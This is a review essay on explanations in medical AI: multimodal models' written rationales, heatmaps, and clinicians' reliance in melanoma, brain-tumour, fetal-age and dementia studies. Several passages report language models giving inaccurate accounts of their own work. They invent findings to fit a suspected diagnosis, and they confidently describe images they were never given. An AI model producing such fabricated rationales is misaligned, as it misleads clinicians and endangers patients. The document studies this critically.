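A rationale can also be wrong about the patient when the diagnosis is right. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind the tumour studies) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference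 material.

Physicians found a flaw in the rationale for 35.5% of the correct answers, or about 60 cases. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Some of these flaws were minor, and usually only one physician judged each case. Still, if the model misdescribed an image but chose the right diagnosis, the description probably did not lead it to that diagnosis.

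Later models were still weakest at reading images. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) splits models' explanations into steps and uses GPT-5 to grade each one. Misread images accounted for 69% of the errors in steps that were critical to the diagnosis.

*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The study paired 40 real chest X-rays with artificial photographs of the outside of the body. In each mismatched pair, the X-ray suggested a disease and the photograph showed something harmless that resembled another sign of that disease. The table gives the share of these harmless photographs in which each model described a clinically significant abnormality that wasn't there.

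| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

In one case, the photograph showed nails with pale-yellow polish. Given only the photograph, GPT-6 Astra correctly described polish that made the nails hard to assess. Given the same photograph and an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described the nails as yellow, thickened and excessively curved. These are signs of yellow nail syndrome, a rare disease that also causes fluid around the lungs.

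That rationale presents the nails as a reason for the diagnosis, but the suspected diagnosis seems to have shaped the description of the nails. A physician who reads it will count two independent findings when the model derived one from the other. When the photograph did show a sign of the disease, adding the X-ray reduced errors for all three models. The photographs were deliberately difficult, another language model scored the descriptions, and with only 40 photographs of each type the percentages are imprecise (the increase for Gemini alone could be chance). The rates in ordinary practice may be quite different.

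Models also describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models with questions about missing images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often use in testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked 200 times to diagnose a nonexistent brain MRI, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or refused to answer. If a hospital's upload fails, a neurologist could receive a fluent report on a scan that the model never processed.

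Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the reasoning that models wrote with and without an image. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average and wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones. The wording of the questions gave away many answers, so the score is little evidence of the model's skill as a radiologist. However, the explanations show that a model can write a convincing account of an image it has not seen.

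*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models learn to ignore images because, when the question gives away the answer, doing so works almost as well in training as using the image. The training data also contain no examples with the image missing, so a model given no image answers as if it had the kind that usually accompanies such a question, and published medical images mostly show something noteworthy. A hospital can test whether a model's reports depend on the scan by running the same cases with and without it and seeing how much the reports change.

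### Do readers defer to written reasoning?

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that chain of thought can encourage people to defer to a model, though it reports no experiment of its own. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so readers come to treat the program as something that reasons. People don't defer to everyone who can reason, but they do defer if they also think the program is more expert than they are, and decades of publicity about machine intelligence encourage that belief.

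Lack and colleagues say that chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. They cite dermatology experiments in which wrong advice with explanations swayed lay people more than experienced physicians. Yet they recommend discouraging people in general from asking models for reasons. This recommendation is broader than their argument supports, because an effect that varies between readers has to be measured in each group the recommendation covers.

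Palod and colleagues did measure it, but in high school graduates rather than clinicians. They showed 25 participants in each version of the experiment DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
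|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning made people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The table doesn't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The claim fits the one-sided argument better. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments on both sides, but each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

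Participants judged whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument highest, with 83% of ratings favourable, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet the argument had the least connection to how the answer was reached, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it afterwards.

### Written rationales in dementia

Evaluations in dementia have mostly asked experts for their opinion of the text, which measures how plausible an explanation is rather than how useful. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), eight speech-language pathologists rated how far they agreed with explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about ten people's descriptions of a picture. Because the pathologists also received each person's diagnosis and cognitive test score, they could judge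 only whether an explanation fitted a known diagnosis, not whether it would have helped them reach one. *DiagnoLLM* describes a "simulated" user study in which raters with clinical training assessed how trustworthy, clear and actionable its reports were.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that training models to write rationales before predicting patients' risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias made the predictions worse. Poor rationales were not an obvious cause, because a clinical expert had rated the generated rationales highly for medical accuracy and for using only evidence in the patient's record.

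### Checking the claims about the patient

The best case for written rationales is that clinicians can check the facts in them, even if the rationales aren't faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis. Suppose a language model reports that the prospective kidney donor discussed earlier, a healthy man of 58, has chronic kidney disease because his eGFR has been below 60 for three months. The nephrologist opens his record, finds a single result of 62 and rejects the diagnosis. She can do this whether the model used the eGFR, the clinic's code or nothing in particular. A SHAP bar for eGFR would not have given her a false statement to catch. Similarly, a physician who looks at the patient's hands will notice the nail polish.

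Checking a rationale's claims can only catch errors in what the rationale includes. A rationale could correctly state that the man's eGFR is 62 and his creatinine is high, but omit that he is muscular and has normal urine albumin. Every claim would pass the check, but the diagnosis would still be wrong. Asking the model for evidence against the diagnosis as well should help, and the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment tentatively support trying this.

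How well clinicians spot flaws in a model's rationale also depends on their expertise. In the study of GPT-4 with vision, the specialties that scored higher on the quiz also found more of the flawed rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The sample was small, with nine specialties and only one physician in most of them, but the result makes sense because someone who can't read a scan can't correct a description of it. Written rationales may therefore help specialists catch a model's errors more than they help general practitioners, who need the advice more.

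Checking an explanation takes time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the suggestion. A nephrologist needs a few seconds to verify a rationale that gives the date and value of each eGFR result. A neurologist verifying that both hippocampi are small for the patient's age has to read the scan herself or measure their volume, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

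## Whether explanations make clinicians more accurate

An explanation that takes clinicians time to check should improve their diagnoses. Researchers can test whether it does by giving clinicians cases with known diagnoses and counting how many they get right.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

A fair test compares clinicians diagnosing alone, with the model's prediction, and with both the prediction and the explanation. Suppose neurologists reading MRI scans are right 78% of the time alone, 84% with the prediction, and 84.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. A researcher who skipped the prediction-only condition would report that an explainable model raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. That would be true, but a hospital that already shows its neurologists the prediction would gain only half a point by adding the heatmap.

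Researchers usually test the same clinicians in every condition, so that differences in skill between clinicians don't affect the comparison. But if neurologists always see the heatmap last, they have had more practice by then. If practice alone adds two points from one round to the next, the experiment will show a two-point gain even if the heatmap does nothing. To avoid this, researchers can counterbalance the order by giving half of the neurologists the heatmap in the second round and the plain prediction in the third, and reversing the order for the other half. The effect of practice then cancels out in the average.

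A fixed order can also hide an explanation's benefit. A neurologist who has just given her own diagnosis and then reconsidered it after seeing the prediction may be reluctant to change her mind again when the heatmap appears a minute later, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A fixed order is therefore more likely to overstate the explanation's benefit when the rounds are weeks apart, and to understate it when they are moments apart.

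Randomly assigning different clinicians to each condition avoids both problems, but it requires many more people because the groups will differ in skill by chance.

### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used all three conditions in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons whose plausibility ratings were discussed earlier. The participants worked in Canada, and 21 of them were still in training. They had to decide from an MRI scan whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade.

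For each of up to 25 scans, a surgeon answered three times, first before seeing the model's prediction, then after seeing it, and finally after seeing a heatmap. The researchers made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad because it had ranked as the most faithful of 16 methods for this model. The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The heatmap therefore added 0.8 percentage points, but a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in three if heatmaps had no effect (p = 0.35). These averages give every surgeon equal weight, including four who stopped after two or three scans. Weighting all 759 decisions equally gives 82.5%, 86.2% and 86.8%.

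The heatmaps did little to improve the surgeons' individual decisions. After seeing the prediction, the surgeons changed 44 answers, 36 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 28 correct answers. After seeing the heatmap, they changed 13 answers, 9 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5.

The surgeons' accuracy could have improved more. Either the surgeon's first answer or the model's prediction was right for 720 of the 759 decisions, or 95%. Ideal explanations would have helped surgeons choose the right answer in all of those cases, making them 95% accurate, but they ended up about as accurate as the model alone. Jin and colleagues cite a similar result for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where predictions made doctors more accurate but adding heatmaps brought no further improvement.

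Interviews with five of the surgeons suggest a reason. The heatmap showed where the model had found something, but not what it was or why it counted towards one grade. One surgeon wondered whether a bright area marked dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but the map did not highlight a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere. Many surgeons also rarely wanted an explanation. When asked before each heatmap appeared whether they wanted one, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to want one when the model's grade differed from theirs.

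Jin and colleagues warn that anchoring may have affected the result, since participants had always answered twice before seeing the heatmap. They also chose the study's size to detect the effect of the prediction, and estimated that 13 participants would be enough for that. The effect of a heatmap is likely to be much smaller, so although the study is good evidence against a large benefit from these heatmaps, it can't rule out a gain of a point or two.

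### Two studies of melanoma

A better explanation might name what the model detected. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that does this for magnified photographs of skin. It detects features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. If it finds at least two features of melanoma, it diagnoses melanoma, and otherwise it diagnoses a nevus, or mole. The screen shows each feature's name and outlines the area where the model detected it. The names are faithful by design, because the diagnosis follows from them. The outlines come from Grad-CAM and have its weaknesses.

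The study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. They diagnosed the same 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% working alone in the first round, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis in the second, and 73.2% with the diagnosis and the explanation in the third. As with the neurosurgeons, the model's diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain with the explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

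A year later the group reported a different result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with a revised model while a camera or headset tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, a gain unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.013). The study had no round without AI, so it measures the effect of the explanation but not of the prediction.

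With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Each judged only eight melanomas and eight nevi, so a single changed answer moves a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points. The average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist, and someone who did worse may have changed only one answer. Researchers would have to test each dermatologist on many more images to learn whether explanations reliably harm some of them.

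Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped in 2025 but not in 2024. In 2025, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, the model was more accurate, and the screen showed only the explanation with the highest model confidence. Any of these may be right, but the two results may also be compatible. Based on my calculations from the reported p-values, the 2024 data fit any effect from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three, and the 2025 data fit a gain of between about half a point and five points, so a true gain of two points would fit both.

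The number of clinicians needed to detect a gain depends on how much the gain varies between them. When each clinician takes part in both conditions, an approximate formula is

$$n\approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is the true average gain, s is the standard deviation of the gain across clinicians, and n is the number of clinicians that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In the 2025 study, s was about 9.7 points. With that s, a study would need 94 dermatologists to detect a gain of 2.8 points and about 740 to detect a gain of one point. The 25 dermatologists who wore the headset improved by 2.3 points, almost as much as the whole group, but the group was too small for this gain to be statistically significant. Non-significant results in this field often mean only that too few clinicians took part.

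Both melanoma studies always showed the explanation in the last round. The 2025 article argues that this fixed order matters little because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But the research it cites is on radiology and concerns memory for particular images, and people can get better at a task even if they do not remember the images. A group that saw the plain predictions twice would have shown how much accuracy rises through repetition. Without one, we cannot rule out that practice produced much of the half-image gain.

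The eye-tracking also suggests that the explanations made more work for dermatologists by giving them more to look at. When dermatologists agreed with the model, their eyes stopped at 14.2 points on average with the prediction alone and 16.7 with the explanation. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested an explanation based on examples. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three rounds. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, much like the networks Rudin proposes, and the explanation showed the matching parts.

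Participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the prediction and 14.3 days with the explanation. The improvement from 15.7 to 14.3 days was not significant (p = 0.6). The researchers used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same ten people took part each time. Comparing each person's own results would probably have been more sensitive, but ten people would still be too few to detect a small benefit.

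Participants reacted to the explanations very differently. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted who benefited, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, and found none that did. With so few participants, they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

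They also point out that the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers aren't trained to estimate a fetus's age by eye, so they may have had more reason than usual to follow the model. Even so, they could have done better by following it more, since its average error was 9.4 days.

| Study and task | Clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, brain tumours | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
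| Chanda and colleagues (2024), melanoma | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025), melanoma | 76 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Nicolson and colleagues, fetal age | 10 | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days' error | 14.3 days' error |

Adding the explanation improved clinicians' accuracy slightly in all four studies, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one. All four studies also added the explanation last. Where researchers measured both steps, the prediction improved accuracy far more than the explanation did.

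### Why the results differ

How much an explanation helps depends partly on how accurate the model is. In these studies, the model alone did about as well as the assisted clinicians or better. When that is true, clinicians can become more accurate by agreeing with the model more often, so an explanation can help just by being persuasive.

The 2024 melanoma data fit this account. With explanations, participants agreed with 79.5% of the model's diagnoses, up from 77.1%. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, although that rise could be due to chance. The model was right on about 81% of images, so these figures imply that agreement with its right diagnoses rose by roughly two points. Accuracy still went up slightly, because right diagnoses were about four times as common as wrong ones. If the model had been right only 60% of the time, the same changes would have lowered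 accuracy by nearly a point. A hospital therefore can't assume that an explanation that helped with one model will help with a less accurate one.

Evidence is inconsistent on whether experts gain more from explanations than novices do. In a 2024 study, participants with more experience of examining magnified skin images tended to gain slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). In a 2025 study, there was no such relationship, perhaps because the researchers measured experience in years of practice instead of how often participants examined such images. By contrast, Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues on X-rays, in which explanations helped people who were not experts in the task but did not significantly help experts. Either pattern is possible, because experts may be better at judging an explanation but novices have more to learn from it.

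Another possible reason is the format of the explanation, particularly whether a clinician can check it against the image. A dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" and sees an outline can look for them inside it, while a neurosurgeon who sees a bright patch has to guess what to look for. Some explanations in the 2024 melanoma study were also hard to check. The model's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma. This gives the dermatologist no reason to think the lesion is harmless, and many participants disagreed with the explanation.

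*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies, includes three on prostate MRI that provide more evidence on format. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps as hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, heatmaps didn't improve lesion detection. A third study gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on medical concepts, and both their ratings and their scoring of lesions improved.

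This fits the idea that clinicians do better with explanations they can check, but the studies also differed in design, and seven radiologists is a small sample. The sonographers' explanations also offered something to check, but their benefit was uncertain. A direct test would keep the scans and predictions the same and randomly vary only the explanation. For instance, some neurologists could see a heatmap over the hippocampus, while others see its measured volume beside the normal range for the patient's age.

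In one study in the review, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed AI explanations. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest one, and found the detailed ones harder to understand.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

It is much easier to ask clinicians whether they like an explanation than to measure whether it makes them more accurate, and the two methods can give very different results. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model's by about 18%, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. A hospital that had surveyed only confidence and trust would have judged the explanations a clear success.

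A rise in a clinician's confidence is an improvement only if it happens mainly when she is right. If her confidence rises equally for right and wrong diagnoses, she will be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague when she needs to. An average rise in confidence doesn't show which has happened.

Another problem with trust ratings is that they partly measure whether the model agrees with the clinician. Chanda and colleagues found in 2024 that trust averaged 7.55 out of 10 when the participant and the model agreed, and 4.8 when they disagreed.

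Trust can also rise without any explanation. The neurosurgeons rated their trust in the model at 5.3 out of 10 before they knew anything about it and 6.7 after reading a table of its test results. Their trust rose no further after they worked through the scans with its predictions and heatmaps, when they rated it 6.6. Test results are also a better reason to trust a model than heatmaps are.

The sonographers became slightly more confident with explanations, but they didn't trust the model more. By the end of the study, their average rating of how comfortable they would be using such a model in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Those who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve their estimates more, with a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error. Some clinicians may therefore be able to tell when an explanation is helping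 them, but ten people are weak evidence for this. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them.

Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of model output and found that they often did this.

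### The quality of the evidence

The systematic review's results appear much more favourable to explanations than those of the experiments above. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. For each outcome, they counted how many of the studies that measured it directly had a positive result.

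| Outcome | Studies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trusted the model or felt confident | 33 | 73% |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians made better diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |

The 68% in the last row combines the effect of explanations with the effect of predictions, because the reviewers accepted comparisons either with clinicians who had no AI or with clinicians who had AI without an explanation. They cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. The share of studies in which the explanation itself helped is probably lower than 68%.

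Counting positive results also gives a study with five clinicians as much weight as one with fifty. The median study had 10 clinicians, and some had only one. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These add up to 52, so one of the counts must be wrong. They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, regardless of its design. A small sample makes a result imprecise rather than biased, but either is a reason not to rely on it.

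Three of the review's summaries of the eight low-risk studies include a result for diagnosis. The neurosurgeons did not improve significantly with heatmaps, and the 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse when given more detail. The 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work with possible COVID-19 patients, and didn't change their diagnoses. This test was realistic, but it provides little evidence about heatmaps in particular, because the predictions had no effect either. The other five summaries cover whether people understood, trusted or liked the explanations. The eight studies don't include the two on melanoma, one of which found a significant gain and the other an uncertain result.

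In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps, because they think such explanations make clinicians actively compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The study they treat as the strongest had 118 participants, whom they describe as non-experts, and compared heatmaps with counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the model's prediction. Counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these don't measure accuracy. Two studies that reported better diagnoses had 10 and 16 clinicians. In the larger one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when clinicians saw similar past cases.

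The evidence against heatmaps is somewhat stronger, because some experiments compared them with the prediction alone. Like the neurosurgeons, 16 orthopaedists did no better when researchers added heatmaps to a model's predictions. None of the 51 studies followed patients to see whether explanations improved their health, or tested whether clinicians learn to use explanations better over time.

### Applying these results to dementia

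The neurosurgeons' task is the closest of these to reading an MRI scan for Alzheimer's disease. Eight studies in the review concerned the brain, but the neurosurgeon study is the only low-risk one that reports a result for diagnosis from brain scans. Its result gives neurologists some reason to expect little help from a heatmap.

In the tumour study, researchers knew the right answers because pathologists had examined the tumours. A similar experiment in dementia might score neurologists against a memory clinic's diagnoses. If the model was trained on the same diagnoses, an explanation that persuades neurologists to follow it will seem to make them more accurate, even where the model has learned the clinic's errors. PET scans or spinal fluid tests for amyloid and tau, or a diagnosis after several years of follow-up, would provide a better standard.

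The participants in the tumour study also saw only the scans. A neurologist usually knows how long a patient has had memory problems and how he did on cognitive tests. This information might make the model's prediction less useful to her but an explanation more useful. For example, if the heatmap is bright over the hippocampus but the patient's memory is normal, she has a reason to look for another cause. A realistic experiment would give neurologists the same clinical notes in all three conditions.

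Such a study would also need patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, such as people with mild cognitive impairment, because neither the prediction nor the explanation would help clinicians much when dementia is obvious.

The evaluations of written dementia rationales described earlier don't fill this gap, because they measured experts' opinions of the text.

### Applying these results to kidney disease

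These experiments are less relevant to the kidney model because they all used images. Ud Din and colleagues excluded models of laboratory values and health records, and they caution against applying their findings to ranked lists of inputs. In the review of kidney models discussed earlier, Suleiman and colleagues found no thorough test of an explanation with clinicians.

Studies of treatment decisions are closer, since they also involve patients' records. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians did not choose antidepressants more accurately with help from a model that was better than they were. According to Nicolson and colleagues, explanations of the model's wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices worse. A good model with an explanation may therefore not help clinicians, but choosing an antidepressant is a very different task from interpreting an eGFR.

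Diagnosing existing kidney disease would be a poor task for such an experiment. Nephrologists can apply the definition themselves, so a prediction or a SHAP plot could help them only a little. A better task would be to estimate something they can't determine from the laboratory report, such as a patient's chance of kidney failure within two years.

Researchers could ask nephrologists to estimate the risk of kidney failure for past patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. The nephrologists would see the laboratory report alone, the report with the model's prediction, or both with a SHAP plot. An estimate's error would be the square of its difference from the outcome, counting kidney failure as 1 and its absence as 0. If a patient's kidneys don't fail, an estimate of 30% has an error of 0.09 and an estimate of 10% has an error of 0.01. The plot is useful if the average error is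 lower with it than with only the report and prediction.

A fourth condition could replace the SHAP plot with a formula that nephrologists can read, such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. This would test Rudin's argument for readable models on clinicians' decisions as well as on the models' accuracy. The study should include enough patients for whom the model's prediction is badly wrong, because an explanation that only makes nephrologists follow the model more closely will look helpful as long as the model is usually right.

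## What clinicians do when the model is wrong

An explanation that makes neurologists follow the MRI model more often can raise their average accuracy and still harm the few patients the model gets wrong. One of them is the healthy 82-year-old man whom the model gave a 0.74 probability of having Alzheimer's disease.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A clinician relies on the model appropriately if she follows its correct advice and rejects its wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

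| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A clinician who rejects a model's wrong diagnosis gets the right one if there are only two possible answers, but can choose another wrong one if there are dozens, as with skin diseases.

A clinician who is more prone to over-reliance than under-reliance can still make more wrong diagnoses through under-reliance if the model is right often enough. Suppose the MRI model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a neurologist rejects 10% of its right predictions and follows 30% of its wrong ones. She is three times as likely to follow a wrong prediction as to reject a right one, but there are four times as many right predictions, so under-reliance leads to eight wrong diagnoses and over-reliance to six.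 If the model were right for only 60 patients, the same habits would lead to six wrong diagnoses from under-reliance and twelve from over-reliance.

If the neurologist agrees with a wrong prediction, that also doesn't show that the model caused her mistake, since she might have made it alone. To measure the model's influence, researchers need either her answer before she saw the prediction or a comparison with cases that clinicians judged without AI.

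### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

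Each clinician was asked to judge two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| Shown to clinicians | Standard model | Biased model |
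|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained a model to estimate age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In a published example, its heatmap is bright over the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The corresponding heatmap from the standard model is bright over a lung.

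The heatmap correctly showed what the model had used, and clinicians know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so few explanations would have a better chance of exposing a fault. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in the patient from the published example, who didn't have it.

To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright areas are bones, work out that bones can reveal age, and conclude that the prediction contains little information about this patient's lungs. She also has to know that models can have this kind of fault. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't know this may take the bright bones for a display error, or assume that the model has found something in them that she can't see. The researchers suggest that training might help,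 and that a text description might work better than an image. A sentence such as "this score is high because the patient appears to be over 80" would let her skip most of these steps.

Heatmaps may have reduced the harm from the bias, but the study's estimate is too imprecise to tell. The loss in accuracy was 2.3 points smaller with heatmaps (2.2 using the table's rounded figures), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have made the loss somewhat worse or prevented much of it. They clearly didn't prevent all of it, because accuracy with the biased model and heatmaps was 4.9 points lower than without AI even at the favourable end of the confidence interval for that comparison.

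These results can be used to estimate roughly what share of predictions would have to be biased to cancel the benefit of AI. If one prediction in five were biased in this way and the rest came from the standard model, clinicians without heatmaps would gain 0.8 × 2.9, or 2.3 points, and lose 0.2 × 11.3, also 2.3 points. With heatmaps, the break-even share would be about one in three, but the estimates are uncertain enough that this apparent advantage could be due to chance.

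### Four kinds of advice on skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of right and wrong advice for several types of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Every participant saw an AI prediction and the model's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the diagnosis the model had predicted, or an explanation written by GPT-4 with vision. The GPT-4 text was a rationale for another model's prediction.

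In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten of them. Average accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each type of advice.

| Shown to lay people | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
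| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each type of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, and the written explanation increased both the most. Wrong advice did significantly more harm with a written explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four types.

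The last column follows from the other two. If the model is right for a share p of images, its right advice adds g points and its wrong advice costs l points, the overall change is

$$\text{net change}=p\,g-(1-p)\,l$$

If ten of the 12 predictions are right, the written explanation gives 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or 7.65 points, and the prediction alone gives 4.73. Both are close to the reported figures.

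The same formula shows what might happen with a less accurate model, if g and l stayed the same. The written explanation adds 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice, so it beats the prediction alone only if p is above 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. But at 58%, people are less accurate with either type of advice than with no AI. The prediction alone starts to help at 63%, and the written explanation at 61%. So whenever the model was accurate enough for its advice to help, the written explanation would produce more right answers on average.

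This result favours written explanations more than the paper's title suggests, but only if all errors count equally. Over the ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the written explanation gains 48 points (10 × 4.8) and loses 13 (2 × 6.5) relative to the prediction alone. The explanation would therefore do more harm than good if the extra errors it caused were at least 3.7 times as serious as those it prevented. That could easily be true for some errors in this task, since mistaking a melanoma for a mole may delay treatment for a cancer that can kill, while the opposite mistake usually leads only to a doctor's visit. Most of the improvement with AI was in identifying moles.

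The effects would probably also change with a worse model. People who noticed frequent mistakes might follow the advice less, which would reduce both g and l. Conversely, an app that had been right for months could make its users less careful than participants who saw only 12 images.

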